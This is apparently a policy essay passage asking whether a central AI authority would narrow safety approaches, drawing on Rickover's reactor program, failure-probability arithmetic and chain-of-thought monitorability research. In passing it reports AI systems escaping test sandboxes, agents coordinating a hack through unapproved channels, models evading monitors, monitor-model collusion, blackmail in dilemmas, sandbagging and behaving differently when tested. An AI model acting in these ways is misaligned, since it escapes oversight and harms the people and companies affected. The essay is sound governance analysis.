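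Someone might object that fusion is weak evidence because the field had to wait for better magnets and electronics however it was organized. It may also have centralized because fusion was hard and the machines were expensive, rather than the other way round. As with sodium, nobody can observe how the losing designs would have developed. If a private company working on another kind of machine overtakes the tokamak, the claim will look much stronger.

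Whether rules restrict experiments also depends on what they regulate. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, report the argument that developers are freer to experiment when the law regulates uses of AI instead of licensing models and setting technical standards. They themselves propose regulating large developers as companies. A duty to report incidents, for example, applies equally well to any architecture, while a required test score may not.

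### How an authority could keep rivals going

Rickover is also the best example of a central authority that didn't fix one approach. *Hyman Rickover and the Birth of Nuclear Power* (Clare, 2026) points out that he pursued two coolants when both looked feasible. An AI authority could likewise pursue two architectures, or two ways of monitoring a model.

A central authority would need money to support more than one approach. Rickover could order a second reactor because the government was paying for both. None of the three bills would make the government the main customer for AI models, so the authority could refuse a model but could not easily order a different one. This seems to be where the comparison is weakest. An authority that can only refuse models will tend to reduce the number of approaches, though it might increase the number if it could also buy them.

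Chessen and Martell (2025) argue in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* that private money is heavily biased toward one family of models. They want the government to fund technical alternatives in case these turn out better or China gets there first. They would pattern this funding on the Apollo program, which cost about 0.4 percent of national income a year, or roughly $100 billion today.

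An evaluation office would have far less. The memo on the executive order suggests $30 million to $75 million for the first year of testing. Chessen and Martell say that training a single model might cost $100 billion by 2027. Compared with that figure, the top of the testing budget is

$75 million / $100 billion = 0.075 percent.

The office could therefore pay for small experiments with unusual models but not for a full-sized rival. Small experiments are still useful, though Rickover would have compared most of them to academic reactors.

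Keeping several ways of testing is much cheaper. The independent organizations in the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills could each develop their own methods. So could the outside safety auditors that the leading developers must hire by December 31. That deadline comes from the new Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of in October 2026 (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The drawback is that a company may look for the most lenient auditor.

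Another possibility is a private regulator under government supervision, like FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said in July that the industry and the administration might soon agree on one. A single private regulator could settle on one set of tests, as a government office could, so making it private would not by itself preserve rival approaches.

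An authority could also require each company to use a variety of safeguards. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) reports that a former safety lead at OpenAI wants releases to have "layers of redundancy". Layers that all work the same way add little protection, so a regulator seeking redundancy would have to ask for safeguards of different kinds.

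Rickover's example is awkward for people who rely on it, because he ran two reactor lines for a few years, then chose one and kept the whole fleet on it for the rest of his career. An AI authority that starts with rival approaches will be under pressure to stop funding the one that is behind. Congress could require it to keep some money for alternatives, or bring in outsiders to review its choice every few years, but the published summaries of the three bills don't mention either.

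### Whether companies have already converged

A central authority would have little variety to remove, because the leading language models nearly all use the transformer. In this design, which dates from 2017, each part of a text can draw information from the other parts. Companies train a transformer first to predict text and then to give better answers.

The likeness is easiest to see in models that anyone can download and inspect. In July 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, whose architecture closely followed that of DeepSeek-V3, a rival's model from about half a year earlier. Moonshot mostly changed the proportions, for example using 384 specialized sub-networks per layer instead of 256. OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models, released that August, are also transformers with specialized sub-networks. Companies say much less about their closed models, which could differ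 in ways outsiders can't see.

Training methods spread quickly too. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. It had learned through trial and error to work through a problem at length before answering. By the end of February 2025, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic had each released a reasoning model.

There is less evidence on safety methods, but some of it points the same way. In July 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which urged developers to study and preserve the ability to catch bad behavior by reading a model's written reasoning. They described this as an addition to other methods, so the paper shows shared interest in the technique rather than agreement on a single method.

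These companies compete hard and still ended up with similar models, much as American power companies all ended up with water reactors. So an authority would probably destroy less variety than its critics claim, at least in architecture. But it could still do harm. Milton Shaw narrowed reactor research after water reactors were already dominant, which made it harder for other designs to catch up.

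AI also differs from the reactor market in how fast companies copy each other. Within six months of o1's release, three competitors had changed how they trained their best models. Companies that can adopt a new method this quickly can also drop an old one quickly, so similarity among AI companies at any moment is weaker evidence of lock-in than similarity among reactors, which take years to build.

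### How fast methods change

A technical rule for AI could go out of date quickly. If an authority had written detailed tests in the summer of 2024 for models that answer at once, it might have had to revise them within about six months, because by then four leading companies had reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

Rules about how to inspect a model would carry a similar risk. A model contains a very large number of neurons, small units that each compute a number from their inputs. Many researchers have thought that a single neuron often mixes several unrelated concepts, and they have put a lot of work into additional tools to separate the concepts.

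An authority that required every company to use those tools would be writing one theory of how models work into its rules. If the theory turned out to be wrong, companies would have to keep following it until someone changed the rules.

Reactor engineering moved more slowly than AI does. The water prototype first ran more than four years after Westinghouse signed its contract, and the facts about sodium that mattered in 1948 still mattered in 1956. Under the SAFE draft, most measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call a very long wait at the current pace of AI. A detailed technical standard could be out of date by the time it took effect.

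A model is also easier to replace than a submarine's reactor. Replacing Seawolf's reactor took the ship out of service for well over a year, whereas AI companies expect to replace their models regularly. If an authority did lock companies into one approach to AI, the main obstacles to leaving it would be the rules and the people who apply them, and Congress can change rules in less time than a shipyard needs to replace a reactor.

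### How well tests reveal faults

Parallel development works only if tests can show which design is better. The leaks in the sodium prototype were easy to detect and locate.

AI tests are harder to interpret. Suppose testers tell a model that it is in a simulation, but a faulty setup connects it to the internet, and it breaks into a real company's system. The testers have to work out whether the model ignored signs that the system was real or believed what they had told it. If it ignored such signs, the test revealed a fault that a correctly isolated test might have missed.

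Some faults may appear only when many models work together. The Federation of American Scientists reports that hundreds of OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) used unapproved message boards to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Testing the agents one at a time would probably not have predicted this.

AI does have one advantage, because a tester can repeat a test thousands of times at little cost. If each run has a chance p of catching a fault, and the runs are independent, then

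chance that n runs all miss it = (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each run of a test has a 30 percent chance of catching a fault, ten runs will all miss it less than 3 percent of the time. But if the test can't detect that kind of fault at all, more runs won't help. An authority that relied on one kind of test could become very confident in the wrong model, so it would gain more from adding a second kind of test than from repeating the first.

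A central authority may be short of staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan in which CAISI must evaluate each model but can't block it, and a company may go ahead if the evaluation is late. The institute points out that this check matters only as far as the agency can keep up. Because there are only about five leading companies, it thinks government testing could be faster than building a private testing industry. An agency short of people and time will be tempted to run the same few tests on everyone, and companies will then train their models with those tests in mind.

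### Who pays

Rickover's power over design depended heavily on the Atomic Energy Commission's money and its legal monopoly on nuclear research, which left a contractor whose design he refused with nowhere else to take it. Industry even needed his help to produce zirconium, the metal that encased the water reactors' fuel. Yang says the companies the Commission first hired were slow to produce it on a large scale, so Rickover had Bettis work out how to make it before he opened the work to bids.

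AI companies have their own investors and customers, and they can sell to almost anyone. If an authority refused to let one of them release a model, the company could keep studying the same approach and come back with a better version. General Electric wanted that kind of freedom in the 1950s, when it offered to build its own facilities, but it still needed the Navy to buy the reactor.

Private money only partly protects unusual ideas, though. Investors want a return, and they may drop an approach if they doubt that regulators will ever approve it. They have also put most of their money into transformers without the government ordering them to. Independence makes it easier for a company to resist an authority, but gives it no particular reason to try something different.

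These differences suggest that an evaluation office would probably standardize tests and monitoring methods well before it standardized architectures. The SAFE draft's power to limit what goes into a model could be an exception. A cap on computing power, for example, would favor the methods that use it most efficiently, and might push companies away from the large transformers they all build now.

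## Whether a single approach to AI would be safer or more dangerous

Whether standard tests and monitoring would make AI safer depends on how safety methods fail and on whether we need all of them to work or only one.

### A numerical example

Suppose three AI companies each develop their own method of keeping a model under control. Each method has a 20 percent chance of failing, and the failures are independent. Alternatively, an authority could have all three companies use one method, test it much more thoroughly and get its chance of failing down to 10 percent. (All these numbers are made up.)

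In research, one success is usually enough, because everyone can then copy the method that works. With three methods,

chance that all three fail = 0.2³ = 0.8 percent.

The single method fails 10 percent of the time, so using three different methods is far better here, even though each of them is worse than the single method.

Now suppose the companies release their models, and one failure anywhere would be ruinous. If each model relies on a different method,

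chance that at least one fails = 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49 percent.

If all three models use the well-tested method, and a flaw in it would affect all of them, the chance is only 10 percent. In this case the single method is far better.

Some of that advantage comes from the extra testing. To see what sharing a method does by itself, suppose the shared method also fails 20 percent of the time:

| | Three different methods | One shared method |
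| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one model fails | 49% | 20% |
| All three models fail | 0.8% | 20% |
| Average number of models that fail | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Sharing a method makes failures happen together without changing their average number. This is safer if a single failed model could cause an irreversible catastrophe, since more failures at the same time would hardly make things worse. But it is more dangerous if the damage is limited and people could otherwise switch to a model that still works.

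A company can also use several methods on the same model. If it runs three independent monitors and any of them can stop a harmful action, only one has to catch it, even after release, and all three miss it only 0.8 percent of the time. An authority could therefore require every company to use the same three monitors. This would give each model varied protection even though every company took the same approach. The drawback is more false alarms, because if each monitor wrongly stops 2 percent of harmless actions, the three together stop up to 6 percent.

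The argument for variety in research assumes that a failed experiment does little harm. The Navy's sodium prototype ran inside a steel sphere, but AI experiments can be harder to contain. The UK government's AI Security Institute accidentally set up a cybersecurity test that was impossible to solve. The model it was testing wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into the institute's test system. The model did no damage, but a more capable one might have. More varied research also means more experiments that could escape, so it needs good containment.

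### Common-cause failure

The 0.8 percent figure is correct only if the methods fail independently. The obvious danger of a single approach is common-cause failure, but methods that look different can also share a flaw.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a flaw that breaks all three companies' methods. If each method still fails 20 percent of the time overall, its chance of failing when the shared flaw is absent is about 11 percent. Then

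chance that all three fail = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11³ ≈ 10 percent.

This is more than twelve times the earlier figure and about the same as the figure for the single well-tested method. The three methods still differ in half of the ways they can fail, but variety has almost no advantage left in research. The chance that at least one fails drops from 49 to 37 percent, because more of the failures coincide.

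Different companies' AI models may share flaws because they have similar architectures and learn from similar text. Monitors can share these flaws too. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically use one advanced AI agent to watch another. If both learned from similar data, the monitor may have trouble spotting the mistakes the agent is most likely to make. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists collusion between the monitor and the model as another way monitoring can fail.

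An authority that wants variety should ask how each method would fail, not just count the methods. For example, three companies might use three different monitors to read what their models write, but all three monitors would be much less useful if models stopped writing down their reasoning.

### What a rule for everyone could protect

Companies may drop a safety feature that makes their models less capable or more expensive, because keeping it could lose them customers to competitors that don't have it. A rule that applies to all companies removes this disadvantage, and this is the best argument for letting an authority impose some uniformity.

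Written reasoning is a good test of the argument. A monitor can read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls such monitoring promising but possibly fragile, and asks developers to consider how their design decisions would affect it.

In December 2026, AISI reported that models were becoming harder to monitor. They can solve harder problems without writing out the steps, and they are better at leaving something out of their reasoning when a tester asks them to. Because the testers asked explicitly, this second result doesn't show how often models leave things out in ordinary use. When AISI told models to break out of weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. AISI thinks monitoring is still useful and that no other method can yet fully replace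 written reasoning.

Ordinary progress seems to be part of the cause. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI, found that models which are better at predicting text before further training can later do more without writing out their reasoning. Some changes in architecture have the same effect. Wang and colleagues used indirect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, which they call imperfect, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models improve. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), collects evidence for the same link and asks all leading companies to publish their own figures.

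So a company can lose this safeguard without deciding to. OpenAI told Axios that its Astra model writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was not intentional (Mills 2026, *AI models are becoming unknowable*). This makes a rule more useful, because without one a company might notice the loss only after training a better model, when it would be most reluctant to hold that model back. But if better prediction makes reasoning less visible, a strict rule could also stop companies from using their best models.

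OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, seems to accept that companies need outside help. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), he wrote that OpenAI would unilaterally hold back further scaling if necessary, but that "broader interventions are required". In a commentary on the essay, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Pachocki published it quickly because reports about Astra's architecture might start a race to the bottom. If rivals believed OpenAI had gained an advantage by making reasoning less visible, they might do the same. OpenAI disputed one of those reports, but the report could start a race even if it was false.

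A rule might not have to forbid better models. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its final output. This improved monitoring in all three of the tested models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. It also helped with some models that had not been altered in this way. The training doesn't use a monitor, so it avoids directly teaching the model to write what a monitor would rate highly. Before requiring it, an authority would need to know whether it works on the largest commercial models and how much it would reduce their performance.

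What the rule asks for matters a great deal. A company could satisfy a rule that models must write out their reasoning with text that has little to do with how the model reached its answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* describes monitoring as a chain of five conditions, all of which must hold, and proposes an indicator for each one. If each condition held 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, then

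chance that all five hold = 0.95⁵ ≈ 77 percent.

A rule that checked only whether the text existed would therefore miss most of what can go wrong. Asking companies to publish all five indicators would give the authority more information and still let companies improve the weak ones in different ways.

The 2025 paper asked developers to evaluate and report how well their models can be monitored. The European Union's code of practice already turns that request into a filing to the EU's AI Office, according to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026). A duty to report leaves companies free to choose their methods, but it protects less than a required design, because a company can report that its model has become harder to monitor and still release it. An authority could also require a company to explain any large loss in how well its model can be monitored, and to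 add another safeguard before release.

O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that AI must not become more capable at the expense of our ability to examine it. That is a good basis for a rule, as long as the rule doesn't define examination as reading text. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in *Loss of Oversight*, described how several kinds of evidence about models could become less useful. They drew on 25 expert interviews and looked at models' behavior, written reasoning, internal activity and memory, as well as training for honesty. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, had found that many of the properties monitoring depends on were weakening, some faster than they had expected. Written reasoning is worth protecting for now, but an authority that built all its rules around it would depend on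 a method that is already weakening.

### How an authority could choose the wrong method

The main danger of a single approach is that the authority may choose a method because it does well on the authority's own tests. An experiment by Anthropic shows how this could happen. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) wanted to stop the company's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, where a model with a strong goal could pursue it by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

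Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples, similar to the test, in which the model declined to misbehave. Its rate of misbehavior on the test fell only from 22 percent to 15 percent. They then rewrote the examples so that the model also reasoned about its values, and the rate fell to about 3 percent. A larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1 percent.

An authority that looked only at the test would probably have approved this training. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

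Training on a different kind of example did as well on the test and carried over much better to other situations. In these examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. The test is quite different, because the model itself faces the dilemma and can act. The advice examples matched the best test result with about 3 million tokens (pieces of words) of training text, while the examples that resembled the test needed 85 million. The model trained on the advice examples also did better on the audits.

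The result is easy to put in terms of evidence. For an authority deciding whether a method is sound,

odds that it is sound after passing = odds before × (chance a sound method passes / chance an unsound one passes).

If sound and unsound methods are equally likely to pass, a pass gives the authority no evidence that a method is sound. If a sound method is four times as likely as an unsound one to pass a separate audit, a pass raises even odds that the method is sound to four to one.

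Anthropic had used examples like those in the test to train two models that it released, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than some later models. If an authority had required a low score on this test, every company would have had a reason to train its models in the same way, and the mistake could have affected all of their models instead of only Anthropic's.

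A rule that required the better method could also go wrong. When Anthropic left out one step, in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit the company's statement of how it should behave, the rate of misbehavior rose from about 1 percent to 19 percent. A rule that only required companies to train their models on ethical advice would have allowed both versions. Anthropic also had some success with documents about that statement and stories about AIs behaving well. In another experiment, the two together cut the rate of blackmail from 65 percent to 19 percent, though neither was aimed at the test.

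Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that identical alignment training can give two models different values if the models learned from different documents beforehand. An authority that tested a method on one company's model therefore could not assume that the method would work on another's. Requiring one method might give less uniformity than assumed in the numerical example, and less of the benefit from thorough testing.

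Kutasov and colleagues' findings come from one company, which ran both the test and the audits, and most of the experiments used older, smaller models. The advice training may not stop a model from learning to exploit mistakes in how its training tasks are scored. A test by another organization, on models it did not build, would be better evidence that the training works generally.

Models may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that a model could seem cooperative in a test and then resist shutdown in use. It adds that developers had used two models to debug the systems that test those same models. This is another possible common cause of failure, since a model with bad aims could weaken the test meant to reveal them. Researchers learned much of what they know about models deliberately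 doing badly on tests by reading the models' written reasoning, so losing that reasoning would also make the authority's tests less reliable.

### Keeping rival methods until a test

The most direct way to avoid a bad choice is to delay choosing. An authority could pay for two or more prototypes, as Rickover did with water-cooled and sodium-cooled reactors, and promise not to drop any of them before a predetermined test.

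Richard Nelson, an economist at the research institute RAND, studied when this is worth paying for. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, an early version of a paper he published in 1961, thought parallel development suited the Air Force best under these conditions:

- The Air Force wanted a large technical advance.
- Nobody could be sure which approach was best.
- Prototypes were cheap compared with the whole system.

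RAND's summary of the study adds that early work must be able to remove much of the uncertainty. In some cases it could even make sense to fully develop and test several systems before awarding the production contract.

A simple example shows why the cost of a prototype matters. Suppose the value of each approach is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and building a prototype reveals it. If the authority builds n prototypes and picks the best, then on average

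value of the best = 100 × n / (n + 1).

If each prototype costs 10, the results are:

| Prototypes | Average value of the best | Total cost | Net value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 2 | 67 | 20 | 47 |
| 3 | 75 | 30 | 45 |

Building two prototypes is best here. If each prototype cost only 2, it would be worth building six. If the authority already knew that every approach was worth between 40 and 60, a second prototype would add only about 3, which is less than its cost of 10. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, similarly concluded that it is worth supporting more approaches when the possible benefits are greater and each approach is less likely to succeed.

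AI clearly meets Nelson's first two conditions. Whether it meets the third depends on what the authority wants to compare. Rival monitors can be cheap, and so can rival ways of training a model to behave well, as Anthropic's experiment with 3 million tokens shows. A rival architecture may be extremely expensive if its faults appear only at full size. An authority could therefore afford many safety methods but perhaps no more than one or two new architectures.

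The test is the weak point, because companies can train for it if the authority publishes it and can't tell whether it is fair if the authority keeps it secret. A fixed date also favors whichever method is ready first. The sodium reactor was about two years behind the water reactor, perhaps as much because of Knolls as because of sodium. An authority could reduce this problem by giving each method equal money and computing power instead of the same deadline, but the slower methods would then delay the decision.

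An industry that delays settling on a standard also delays the gains from having one. David and Rothwell (1996), in *Standardization, diversity and learning*, studied the trade-off between gaining experience with one nuclear plant design by building it repeatedly and learning about more designs by building different plants. *Standardization, Diversity, and Learning in China's Nuclear Power Program* applies their work to China, where four suppliers from four countries were providing the reactors at four sites around 2000. China had so many suppliers partly because financing was limited, not simply because it planned to learn about different reactors.

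There is some evidence that variety makes reactors perform worse in operation. *The Effect of Industrial Structure on Learning by Doing* (Lester, 1993) compared American and French water-cooled plants. It found that the American plants performed considerably worse, partly because the country used several types and partly because few American sites had more than one reactor. This fits the first numerical example, in which variety is most useful while engineers are looking for a good design and a standard becomes more useful once they are running it.

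An authority can try several nuclear plant designs and then standardize, but AI companies keep changing their methods while people use the current models. An AI standard would have to cover the models in use without stopping research on their replacements. That might mean stricter rules for releasing models than for running small, well-contained experiments. The authority would then have to decide when an experiment is too large or too dangerous for the looser rules, and companies would have an incentive to stay just under the limit.

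### Checks on the authority's choice

A second safeguard is to have one office choose which methods to support and another check whether they work. The case for it is much the same as the case for separate audits in Anthropic's experiment. Suppose the first office approves an unsound method 20 percent of the time, and the second fails to catch it 20 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the unsound method gets through both only

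0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent

of the time. But if both offices rely on the same test, the figure could be as high as 20 percent. The second office would need its own tests and engineers, and preferably people who had not spent their careers on the method they were judging.

A second office can also block good methods. If each office independently rejects 10 percent of them by mistake, 1 − 0.9² = 19 percent of good methods will fail to pass both. Letting the checking office publish its objections and demand a second test, but not veto a method, could limit this problem, though it would also make the office easier to ignore. Skilled evaluators are also scarce, so two offices may each be weaker than one would have been.

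Congress could also fund alternatives with money that the authority cannot cut. This is useful when a method fails its first trial by bad luck, since the authority will have little reason to try it again. It also gives engineers who disagree with the authority somewhere to work. Milton Shaw's laboratories had no protected funding when he put his division's money into one breeder reactor.

The fund would support some bad ideas, and their backers would ask for more time whenever the ideas failed. Its managers would need the power to end a project, but not to return its money to the favored method. A tenth of a $75 million annual evaluation budget would give the fund $7.5 million, which might pay for many experiments on monitors and safety training if researchers could get access to companies' models. Congress could still cut the fund, even if the authority couldn't.

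The last safeguard is a fixed expiry date for each technical rule. To renew a rule, officials would have to defend it again with current evidence, instead of leaving critics to prove that it should go. It is difficult to decide how often rules should be reviewed. AISI's researchers saw some properties weaken faster than they expected in the seven months between their two 2026 reports, so even an annual review might be too slow for rules about monitoring. But very frequent reviews would make it hard for companies to plan and would take evaluators away from testing models.

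An automatic end date is also risky for the rules that provide the most protection. Companies that would save money by dropping a safeguard would have a strong reason to delay the review until the rule expired. Congress could instead keep the rule in force until the review ends, but officials who like the rule would have a reason to delay. A reasonable compromise might be to let requirements to use a particular method expire but keep requirements to report results. The authority could also hold a review early if a published indicator, such as how well a monitor can predict a model's actions from its reasoning, falls below a level set in advance. That would tie the timing to the evidence, but it would also give companies a reason to train their models to do well on the indicator.
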